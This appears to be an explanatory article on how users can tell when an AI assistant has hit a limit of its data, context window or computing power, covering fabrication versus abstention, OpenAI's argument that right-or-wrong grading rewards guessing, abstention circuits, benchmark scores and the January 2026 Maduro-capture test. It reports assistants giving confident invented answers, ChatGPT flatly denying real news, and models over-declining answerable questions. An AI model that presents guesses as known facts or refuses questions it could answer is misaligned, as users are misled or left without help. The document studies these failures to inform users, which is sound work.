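# How to tell when an AI assistant has been asked for something beyond its data or computing power

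## What an assistant can draw on, and how it responds when that is not enough

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that responds to requests made in ordinary language. Its central part is a language model, a network trained on a very large body of text that produces a reply one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, puts the English average at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The conventional software around the model includes the developer's standing instructions, the code that reads uploaded files, the connections to other programs, and the interface in which the user types. Here, "assistant" means the whole product and "language model" means only the network. Many of the limits that users meet come from the surrounding software.

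People can ask a general-purpose assistant for anything, so they regularly ask for something it cannot supply. The request may involve a fact the model never learned, an event after its training data ended, an image or file that never arrived, a program the assistant cannot reach, a document longer than it can take in, or a calculation longer than it can carry out. Sometimes the assistant says it cannot do what was asked, and sometimes an error message appears. The assistant can also give a fluent, specific answer that has no basis. The user often sees only the text and has to work out which of these has happened.

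A user might ask "How many rows in the attached sales file have no region?" without noticing that the upload failed. The assistant then receives the question without the file. How it responds depends on what else it has to work from.

### Four things an answer can rest on

Some answers rely on what the model learned in training. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it predicts text well, and what the model learned about the world is spread across those numbers, where the user cannot look it up. This knowledge extends to the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The cutoff is imprecise. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information up to July 2025, but describes the model's knowledge as most reliable only up to January 2025. Training may well have given a model a good idea of what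 sales files look like, but it cannot have supplied the contents of this particular file.

The user's own material has to come in through the context window, the largest number of tokens that the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the training data. The developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents, images, descriptions of the available programs and the reply all take up room in it. The number of words that fit in a window of a given size varies between models, because they can split the same text into different tokens. According to a May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview*, a window of one million tokens held about 555,000 words on one Claude model and about 750,000 on another.

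Users see only part of what is in the context window. The screen shows their messages and the assistant's replies, but usually not the developer's instructions or the text that the software extracted from a file. The screen can also show messages that are no longer in the window, because a chat interface may drop the oldest ones to make room or replace them with a summary, as Anthropic does in long conversations on paid plans with code execution switched on. Similarly, a file icon beside a message shows that the interface accepted the file, but not whether any of its rows reached the model.

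A third source is tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a web search, a code runner or a file reader. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. For the sales file, the model would do best to write a few lines of code that load the table and count the empty cells in the region column. Some interfaces show the user the code and its output, while others show a brief notice or only the finished reply.

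Finally, an answer depends on the computation the assistant does before replying. Many current models can first write out intermediate steps, in tokens that OpenAI describes as internal reasoning and does not show as answer text. The user notices a delay and perhaps sees a short summary. More steps allow longer chains of work, but they take more time, cost more money and fill more of the context window. Counting blank cells by reading down a long table takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the total wrong.

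### One request and the replies it can produce

Suppose the sales file has 1,200 rows, 47 of which have no region. The replies below are invented examples of familiar kinds. The first two, included for comparison, assume that the assistant did receive the file.

| Outcome | Did the file arrive? | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | "There are 47 rows with no region." |
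| Ordinary mistake | Yes | "There are 41 rows with no region." |
| Fabrication | No | "There are 38 rows with no region." |
| Decline | No | "I don't see a sales file in this conversation. Could you attach it again?" |
| Visible failure | No | "Upload failed. Please try again." |
| Refusal on policy grounds | Either | "I can't help with that." |

The first three replies differ only in the number they give, so a user who does not already know the count cannot tell from the wording whether a reply is correct.

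A fabrication is a specific answer that the assistant presents as known, read or computed when it had no basis for it. The figure 38 is a fabrication because it did not come from any file. If the assistant had happened to write 47, that would also have been a fabrication, because nothing connected the number to the data. An ordinary mistake is a wrong answer that came from a real attempt on real data. The assistant might have answered 41, for example, because six of the rows had "N/A" in the region column and the code counted that as a region. Someone could find and fix that error by looking at the code, but the 38 has no working to inspect. Published error rates often do not separate the two. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), for instance, sorts answers to factual questions into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, so both 41 and 38 would count as errors.

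An assistant declines when it says that it cannot meet the request or does not know the answer. Researchers call this abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, defines it as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum. A reply such as "I can't open the file, but I suppose about 5% of the rows have no region" is a partial abstention, and a hazardous one if the reader copies the percentage. The survey does not count ignoring or reframing the question as abstention. An assistant that explains how to filter a spreadsheet for blanks without mentioning the missing file may have been somewhat useful, but it has not declined. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for assistants that carry out tasks with tools. It counts only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, so stopping silently halfway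 does not qualify.

A visible failure is an error message, a timeout or a reply that breaks off. It usually comes from the software around the model. It is irritating, but users can see that something went wrong, so they are less likely to mistake it for a usable answer than they are a fabrication.

The last row of the table covers policy refusals because they can look exactly like a decline. In a policy refusal, the assistant may well be able to produce the answer, but its developer has ruled such answers out. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. Its "cannot" group includes missing skills, media the model cannot handle, knowledge cutoffs and missing context. Its example of missing context is a request to fix a program that the user has not supplied, which is the same problem as in the sales file example. The groups can overlap, as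 when someone asks for a graphic image from a model that cannot produce images.

Users often can't tell from the wording of a refusal whether their request broke a policy or exceeded the assistant's abilities. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 23% gave no reason, and for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the share was 92%. These percentages don't carry over to harmless requests, such as questions about spreadsheets, but "I can't help with that" could be a reply to either kind. Messages written by software developers can be just as ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the sample code for handling a safety refusal prints "Claude was unable to process this request", which could also describe a failed upload. The data returned with the refusal names the policy category,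 but users see it only if the application's developer passes it on.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Attaching the file again solves the first problem and does nothing for the second.

### Why a model has no error state for missing knowledge

A database that holds no record under a given name can return "not found". A language model has no equivalent result, for a reason that lies in how it produces text. At each step the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

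p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum taken over all tokens j.

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Whatever the input, the probabilities add up to one, so there is always a next token to pick. This is true even at the end of a reply, which the model marks with a special token.

Suppose the reply so far reads "There are". If a tool has just put the count, 47, into the context window, nearly all the probability should fall on that number. If the window holds only the user's question, the probability may spread over dozens of plausible numbers, and the software picks one. The user cannot tell from the screen which of these happened. The mention of "the attached sales file" in the request makes matters worse, because the most natural continuation of a text that presupposes a file also presupposes it. Unless the software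 writes a notice of the failed upload into the window, the only sign of trouble is that the file's contents are missing from it.

The spread of probabilities gives some warning that a request is beyond the software, but it also reflects harmless choices of wording, such as whether to open with "There are" or "I found". Von Recum and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from 2021 and 2024, in which a model's confidence in its predictions was an unreliable guide to what it could answer.

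The technical record of a reply also does not show whether the model lacked the knowledge to answer. Anthropic labels each successful reply with one of seven reasons why the text ended. The model may have finished naturally, reached a length limit, hit a stop phrase that the developer chose, called a tool, paused in a long series of tool calls, triggered a safety refusal or filled the context window. None of these reasons indicates missing knowledge. The correct 47, the mistaken 41, the invented 38 and the request to attach the file again would all normally carry the label for a natural ending.

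Declining therefore has to come from further training or from the surrounding software. The first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, contributes little. As OpenAI points out, that text isn't labeled true or false. It includes many people writing "you forgot the attachment", so a model can produce the sentence after this stage, but it hasn't yet been trained to link the sentence to cases where an attachment is missing. Developers try to teach that link in later training. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave a model empty or randomly chosen documents and trained it to answer "unanswerable", which is close to the response needed in the sales file example. In another experiment from that year, researchers replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trained it on the result.

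Researchers disagree about how widely such lessons apply. One group in the survey argues that declining is a general skill that transfers between tasks, while another found that it transferred poorly across subjects and models. If the second group is right, a model that has learned to notice an empty document may still overlook a missing spreadsheet. Other researchers found that this kind of training leads to over-declining, in which a model turns down requests it could have met. Many standard tests, however, discourage declining, since they give a lucky guess more credit than an admission of ignorance. Liu and colleagues found that the ability to decline was largely independent of ability at the task, so making a model better at the task does not appear to solve the problem.

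Wen and colleagues also describe a full procedure for deciding whether to decline. They score three things between 0 and 1: whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the query and response fit human values. If any score is 0, the system declines outright. If all three are 1, it answers. Otherwise, it declines in part, using a rule the designer chooses to combine the scores. For the sales file, the first score should be 0, so the system would decline however confident the model was in "38". But the designer has to supply the scores as well as the rule. Either software or a trained habit of the model must establish that the question refers to a file and that no file is there.

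### Limits that move

Whether users can tell that a limit has been reached is partly a design decision, and companies revise such decisions. Anthropic has used three ways of handling a prompt and reply that together exceed the context window. Its software used to cut the text without notice. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward, it returned an error instead, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. With the 4.5 models and later ones, Anthropic accepts the request and, if the window fills up during the reply, stops the reply there and labels it as cut off for that reason.

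These limits also change as new models are released. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data cutoffs from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives a cutoff of May 2026 for a model released that July, and by October the cutoffs for the four models in Anthropic's *Models overview* had reached June 2026.

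Two people using the same product on the same day can also face different limits. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 was a current model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave its faster version a window of 16,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 on the Plus plan and 128,000 on the Pro plan. Paying users who switched to the slower "Thinking" version had at least 256,000. At 20 tokens a row, the 1,200-row sales file comes to 24,000 tokens, so the whole file would have fitted in the faster version's window on Plus but not on the free plan.

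What an assistant can use also depends on quotas and permissions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate limits for uploading files and analysing data, so a free user might upload the sales file but find the tool for counting its rows unavailable until the quota resets. Engadget's *ChatGPT* reported in August 2026 that the exact free allowances are not public, and OpenAI appeared to have changed how it calculates them the month before. In a workplace, an administrator can switch off web search for everyone. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, access depended on the user's plan, region and workspace settings.

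A list of things that assistants cannot do is therefore likely to be wrong for some readers on the day it appears, and for most within a year or so. A method for checking stays useful for longer. With any model or plan, a user can work out what the answer would have to be based on (here, the rows of one particular file) and then look for evidence, other than the answer itself, that the assistant had it.

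## A fact too rare for the model to have learned

Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, studies why language models make things up. OpenAI reports that when he and his colleagues asked a widely used chatbot for the title of his PhD dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three different wrong dates.

For a research paper that OpenAI published in September 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. The researchers also put the dissertation question to three models that did not search the web. ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but gave the wrong title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and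 Other Topics in Machine Learning". A DeepSeek model placed the dissertation at Harvard and Meta's Llama placed it at MIT, each with a different title. The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. All the invented titles would suit a dissertation in the field, so a reader who did not know the real one would have no reason to doubt them.

Unlike the request about the sales file, these requests were complete. The questions make sense, and somebody has written down the answers. But very few texts mention Kalai's birthday, and training on thousands of other birthdays doesn't help a model predict his.

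### Why a base model gets rare facts wrong

OpenAI's explanation begins with the base model, which is the network after the first stage of training. The researchers compare writing text with the easier task of judging it. In the judging task, which they call Is-It-Valid, a program has to classify each example as valid or not. Half of the examples are valid statements from the training text, and half are random errors.

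Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The researchers prove that, for any base model,

share of errors in what it writes ≥ 2 × (share of examples it misjudges) − |V|/|E| − δ

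where δ is a measure of poor calibration, explained below.

The formula follows from the two ways the judge can go wrong. It can accept an error, which means that the model has given the error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. It can also reject a valid statement, which means that the model has given the statement too little probability. If the model is well calibrated, the missing probability has not gone to the statements the judge accepts. Valid statements below the threshold can hold at most |V|/|E| of it in total, so the rest must have gone to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the judging task.

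For birthdays, the two corrections are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and "I don't know" also counts as valid, so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. The other correction, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. Training tends to close this gap. If the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve the model's predictions, which is what training does. As evidence, the researchers reprint a chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, which shows that the model was well calibrated before the later stage of training and less so after it.

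How often the judge goes wrong depends on whether there is a pattern to learn. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling has plenty of patterns, but birthdays have almost none. To estimate how many such facts a model will have missed, the researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Eight give Einstein's, and the other two are about two different people who appear nowhere else. The "singleton rate", the share of statements about a person mentioned only once, is then 20%. By Turing's method, the next such statement from the same source also has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

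The errors come from people the model has never seen, so the argument would hold even if the model memorised both of the rare birthdays perfectly. The number of facts that appear once lets us estimate how many never appear. When a question concerns one of those unseen people, a model that imitates its training text will give a date about as often as the text does, and the date will almost always be wrong.

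The full result for patternless facts holds with a probability of at least 99%:

share of errors ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. OpenAI says that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. This is a fair approximation only when N is very large. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the formula gives a floor of about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples, the correction is larger than s, so there is no floor. The researchers also prove that a well-calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s, so when N is large the floor is close to the lowest error rate such a model can reach.

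The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- Questions come up as often in use as they do in training.
- Each question has one right answer besides "I don't know", with one way of writing it.
- The right answers are random and independent of each other.

Relaxing some of these assumptions would make matters worse. For instance, real training text contains mistakes, which the researchers expect to cause more errors. Relaxing the independence assumption could reduce errors, because many real facts come with clues. ChatGPT got Kalai's university right, and a person's research field can help a model narrow down their dissertation title a little. Birthdays fit the assumptions much better, which is presumably why the researchers keep returning to them.

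Users can roughly guess how widely people have repeated a fact, but they cannot look up the singleton rate or count how often that fact appeared in the training text. The researchers note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday or dissertation title wrong, while someone else's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. The same model can therefore give one person's birthday correctly and invent another's in the same tone. Rarity doesn't explain every confident error. A model may also repeat a false belief because it is common in the training text.

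The proof also doesn't show that such errors are inevitable in a finished assistant. The researchers describe a simple system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never makes anything up. It would imitate human writing very poorly, with a large δ, but an assistant doesn't have to do so faithfully. Developers can train a base model further so that it declines to answer when it hasn't learned the fact. The second half of OpenAI's argument is about why this further training has not solved the problem.

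### How grading rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. A guess therefore never scores lower than declining, and on average it scores higher if the model has any chance of being right. Even a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. OpenAI examined ten widely used tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide a reply containing made-up information could still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

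The researchers compare models to students who bluff in an exam. Their remedy is also familiar from exams, some of which have taken marks off for wrong answers. They would choose a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1, and tell the model about it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

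p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at t = 0.75 it is 3 and at t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle one as 2.) A threshold of zero brings back ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 includes results on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, so it declined about 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined about 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two points. With t at 0.75, the average scores per question are:

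- o4-mini: 0.24 − 3 × 0.75 = −2.01
- gpt-5-thinking-mini: 0.22 − 3 × 0.26 = −0.56

A program that declined every question would score 0 and beat both models. The older model's lead disappears once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4%. On these figures, the newer model is the better choice for anyone who minds wrong answers even slightly.

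The calculation is a little unfair to both models because it applies a penalty that wasn't mentioned in the test's instructions. Either model might have declined to answer more often if it had been. But in everyday use people rarely say how sure they want the assistant to be, so most of them will see how it behaves without that instruction.

### Objections to the argument, and replies

Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala, of Georgia Tech, described the OpenAI work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". This limitation matters most for the part about grading. The mathematics establishes what a model should do to get the best score, but not that developers train their models with such scores in mind, or that assistants would invent fewer facts if the popular tests changed.

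Kalai presented later evidence in a lecture at MIT in March 2026, which Horokh and Rizzo (2026) wrote up in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*. The lecture included an experiment on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The experimenters built a more cautious version of each model by asking every question twice and answering "I don't know" if the two replies disagreed. The cautious versions made fewer errors but also got fewer questions right. They scored worse than the originals when the question did not mention how the test treated abstentions, and better when it did. All four models also declined to answer more often when told in the prompt that doing so would earn partial credit. So models respond to a scoring rule stated in the prompt, but this experiment doesn't settle whether training under such a rule would change their behaviour when the prompt doesn't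 state one.

A single penalty cannot suit every question. According to Horokh and Rizzo, Anthropic used a test in 2026 that took off one point for each wrong answer. This still encourages a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may be fine for the meaning of an obscure abbreviation, but it is far too low for the safe load of a lift. Kalai proposes stating the confidence threshold in the prompt, so that the best policy is always to answer when confidence is above it. A test can then use several thresholds to check whether the model follows this policy. OpenAI concedes that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm an error does in each use, and that this is impractical to specify.

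A user could likewise ask for an answer only if the assistant is 90% sure, but this may not prevent wrong answers. In the birthday case, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates after the researchers had asked it to reply only if it knew.

InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) pointed out that people also disagree about what "hallucination" means. OpenAI defines it as a plausible falsehood, while others use it for any statement without a basis in the training data or the prompt. OpenAI replies that its lower limit covers both senses, because the proof assumes that the training data is true, so a false statement cannot have a basis in it. That reply works for the proof but is less useful for classifying individual answers. A lucky guess at Kalai's birthday would be a fabrication, like a lucky 47 for the sales file, but a test of factual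 accuracy would mark it correct.

Web search often solves the problem if somebody has published the fact. The researchers agree that search reduces these errors, but add that their point about grading also applies to models with search, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

They also acknowledge that their three categories are crude. A slightly wrong date counts the same as an invented life story. Answering "sometime in autumn" for Kalai's birthday would have been true and could have been useful, but a test that requires the exact date would mark it wrong.

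An updated version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, in an article that Georgia Tech had announced under the title *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. The new title emphasizes grading, the part developers and test designers can change.

### What happens inside the network

The statistical argument leaves out the network's internal workings, which other researchers have studied to find out how a model comes to answer or decline.

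In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study described a circuit, which is a group of parts in the network that work together. This circuit is on by default and pushes the model towards saying that it can't answer. When a question contains a name the model recognises, other parts of the network switch the circuit off. If the name is unfamiliar, the circuit stays on and the model declines to answer.

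This arrangement can fail when the model has learned to recognise a name but hasn't learned the fact being asked for. The name switches off the default, and the model makes up an answer. This may have happened with Kalai, whose name appears on many research papers but whose birthday appears on very few pages. That is only a guess, because the models that failed his questions were not the one Anthropic examined.

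Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi), with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. They looked at the scores that a model gives to possible tokens just before it begins its reply, and calculated a margin:

margin = (highest score for a token that begins an answer) − (highest score for a token that begins something like "I don't know")

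A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and a negative one that it will decline. This prediction was correct in 97.6% of cases.

The test mixed answerable questions with ones that nobody could answer from the information available, such as questions about a passage that did not contain the answer. The models clearly detected the difference, since the margin was higher for the answerable question in about 81% of random pairs containing one of each kind. Yet on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma model.

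To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues searched for the parts of each network that affected the margin most, which were about 5% of the parts in a typical model. A network works through its input in layers, and the parts that pushed towards answering tended to sit in earlier layers than those that pushed towards declining. The push towards an answer had already built up by the time the signal to decline arrived, and that signal was often too weak to reverse it.

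The researchers then strengthened and weakened these parts. A moderate boost to the parts that favour declining cut wrongful answers from about 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but raised over-declining from 32% to about 42% of answerable ones. Even a thousandfold boost did not eliminate wrongful answers. Boosting the parts that favour answering brought over-declining almost to zero. The habit of answering is therefore stronger in these models than the habit of declining.

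Part of the problem seems to be that the network makes poor use of what it has registered. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to decide, from the activity of the same parts, whether the model should answer. It was right in 81% of cases, compared with 69% using the margin alone, and it reduced over-declining from 32% to 13%. The method also worked on two larger models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters. Developers with access to a network could use something like it alongside the more common approach of training the model to admit failure, but a user who sees only the reply could not.

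These findings are encouraging, but they don't transfer directly to Kalai's birthday. Nguyen and colleagues excluded wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, which is the kind of error a rare fact produces. The two studies also differ on where the model starts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku the default was to decline, while in the ten open models the push towards answering came first. Both accounts may be correct, since the models and questions were different. In both, a network can produce a confident reply while containing some sign that it should have declined.

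### Current scores, and the denominator behind them

The most detailed public results on this kind of question come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the threshold rule with t at 0.5. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0.

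When the test came out in November 2025, a model that declined every question would have outscored almost every model tested. Jackson and colleagues found that only three scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The leading companies reached similar scores in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's score to a low rate of wrong answers, and OpenAI's and xAI's scores to a larger number of right ones.

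Scores have risen quickly since then. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the original test with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The company revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Some of the questions are public, so a developer could train a model on them. There is little sign of this, since the 86 models tested when the new version launched did about equally well on the public and private questions.

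Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered only partially or declined. The SimpleQA error rates given above are instead shares of all the questions.

Claude Fable 5.1 illustrates the difference. At its highest effort setting, it answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong (68 − 46), which is its error rate on the SimpleQA basis. The company's hallucination rate counts only the 32% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, and 22/32 is about 69%. A headline could accurately use either figure for how often the model hallucinates.

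The same arithmetic works for the other models. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table uses these rounded figures, so the results for the two newer models could be off by a few points. The table's last column ignores partial answers.

| Model | Test | Right | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of those not answered correctly | Right, out of answers given |
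|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 99% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 33% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |

The tests have different questions, so scores are comparable only between models that took the same test. Claude Fable 5.1 knew more of the answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it was much less likely to decline when it didn't know, so its net score is lower. With the penalty of 3 from the earlier example, it would average about 0.02 points per question, compared with about 0.44 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

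A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model is useful. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was far from the top in both accuracy and net score.

Someone who has just received an answer needs the figure in the last column, which few leaderboards include. On this set of hard questions, about one in four of Claude Fable 5.1's answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Gemini 4 Carbon's. The error rate should be lower for well-known facts and could be much higher for an obscure person's birthday.

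## An event after the training data ended: the capture of Maduro in January 2026

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and his wife, Cilia Flores. News organisations around the world soon reported the capture, so it was not a rare fact like Kalai's birthday. But no language model then in use had learned of it, because they had all finished training before it happened.

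Shortly before 9 am Eastern Time that day, the technology magazine WIRED asked four assistants why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, along with Perplexity, a search service that advertises "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers". Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reprints much of what WIRED published.

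ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", said Maduro was still in power, and blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records", and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". Claude first said that its training data held nothing about such an event, then searched the web. Gemini confirmed the capture. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, also reports that only ChatGPT and Perplexity got the news wrong. Marcus heard about the test that morning from WIRED's executive editor.

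ChatGPT's explanation was plausible because there was misinformation about the raid, even though the capture was real. The European Broadcasting Union's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* traced some of the viral pictures to Google's AI tools, and PolitiFact found signs of AI generation in images of supposed celebrations. Someone who had just seen a dubious photograph might well have accepted the denial.

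### What a model without the news can say

"I have no record of this" is a statement about the model's data, while "this did not happen" is a statement about the world. Whether the first supports the second depends on when the event would have taken place. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds that it happened, given no record = prior odds × P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it did not happen)

Suppose someone tells a model whose training data ended in 2024 that US troops captured Maduro in 2019. If they had, the data would almost certainly include reports of it, so the lack of any is a strong reason to deny the claim. The model would also have no record of a raid in January 2026, but that would be true whether or not the raid happened, so the missing record doesn't change the odds that it did.

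That leaves only the prior odds, meaning how likely such a raid seemed beforehand. These were low, and ChatGPT could fairly have replied that it knew of no such raid and would have thought one unlikely. But it had no basis for saying that Maduro "has not been captured", because that claim covers everything up to the moment of the question. The denial was, in Marcus's word, a fabrication.

Perplexity's reply was slightly better because it included a date. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), in which Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism responds to WIRED's test, calls the reply technically accurate for that reason. This is generous, because the date applies only to the statement that Maduro was still president. The statement that there had been no invasion was undated and already false when Perplexity made it.

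### How an assistant decides whether to search

WIRED gave September 2024 as the knowledge cutoff of the ChatGPT version it used, about 16 months before the raid. ChatGPT could have filled that gap by searching the web, but assistants don't search for every question because a live search costs money and keeps the user waiting. The Tow Center explains that automated routing systems decide when to search, using signals from the question and its context. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask". The companies do not disclose how the routing works.

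The cutoff makes this decision harder because the software has to allow for the possibility that the world has changed since the model's training data ended. Words such as "today" or "latest" would help, but WIRED's question, as Slashdot gives it, contained none. Compared with data from 2024, it looks more like a question with a mistake in it than a question about the news. The model therefore appears to have an adequate answer already, so the assistant may not search at all.

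Perplexity explained its error differently. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to the Tow Center, this meant that something about the wording or context led the system to use less computing power on the question, so the answer may have relied on old data. A user would have no way of knowing that the question had been flagged, or that rewording it might get it more computing power.

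### What users could see in the four replies

| Assistant | Reply | Clue to what the reply rested on |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Denied the capture | No date or source in the published wording |
| Perplexity | Rejected the premise | A date, "late 2025", for one of its statements |
| Claude | Said its training data held nothing on the event, then searched | A stated limit, followed by a search |
| Gemini | Confirmed the capture | News too recent to have come from training |

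Perplexity's date was the only detail in either wrong answer from which a user in January 2026 could at least work out that the information was out of date.

Gemini's clue is weaker than it looks because the question included the claim that the US had captured Maduro, so an assistant could appear to confirm the news just by accepting the premise. Better evidence would be a detail that wasn't in the question, such as the capture of Flores, with a link to a report from that day.

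An answer with links can still be wrong. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a study in which the startup Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors. It used its own AI model to grade the answers, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. A link is still useful if the reader opens it and checks the page.

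### Expected behaviour or a product defect?

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff, but the Tow Center disagreed. When it asked ChatGPT WIRED's question again on 5 January, two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was inconsistent decisions about when to search. The Tow Center considers it "a product defect" if a company advertises live search and its product fails to use it on a straightforward question about current events. It also objected to making users responsible for anticipating a routing error they can't see or control.

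The retest shows that the cutoff alone did not cause the error, since ChatGPT could answer correctly despite it, but it doesn't show what went wrong on 3 January. ChatGPT may have skipped the search, as the Tow Center believes. It may also have searched when the news was only hours old and found too little, or the search tool may have failed. OpenAI may have fixed the problem before the retest. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing about the problem and inferred that the company had "apparently already patched" it. The difference could also be due to chance, since the same question may trigger a search on one attempt but not on the next.

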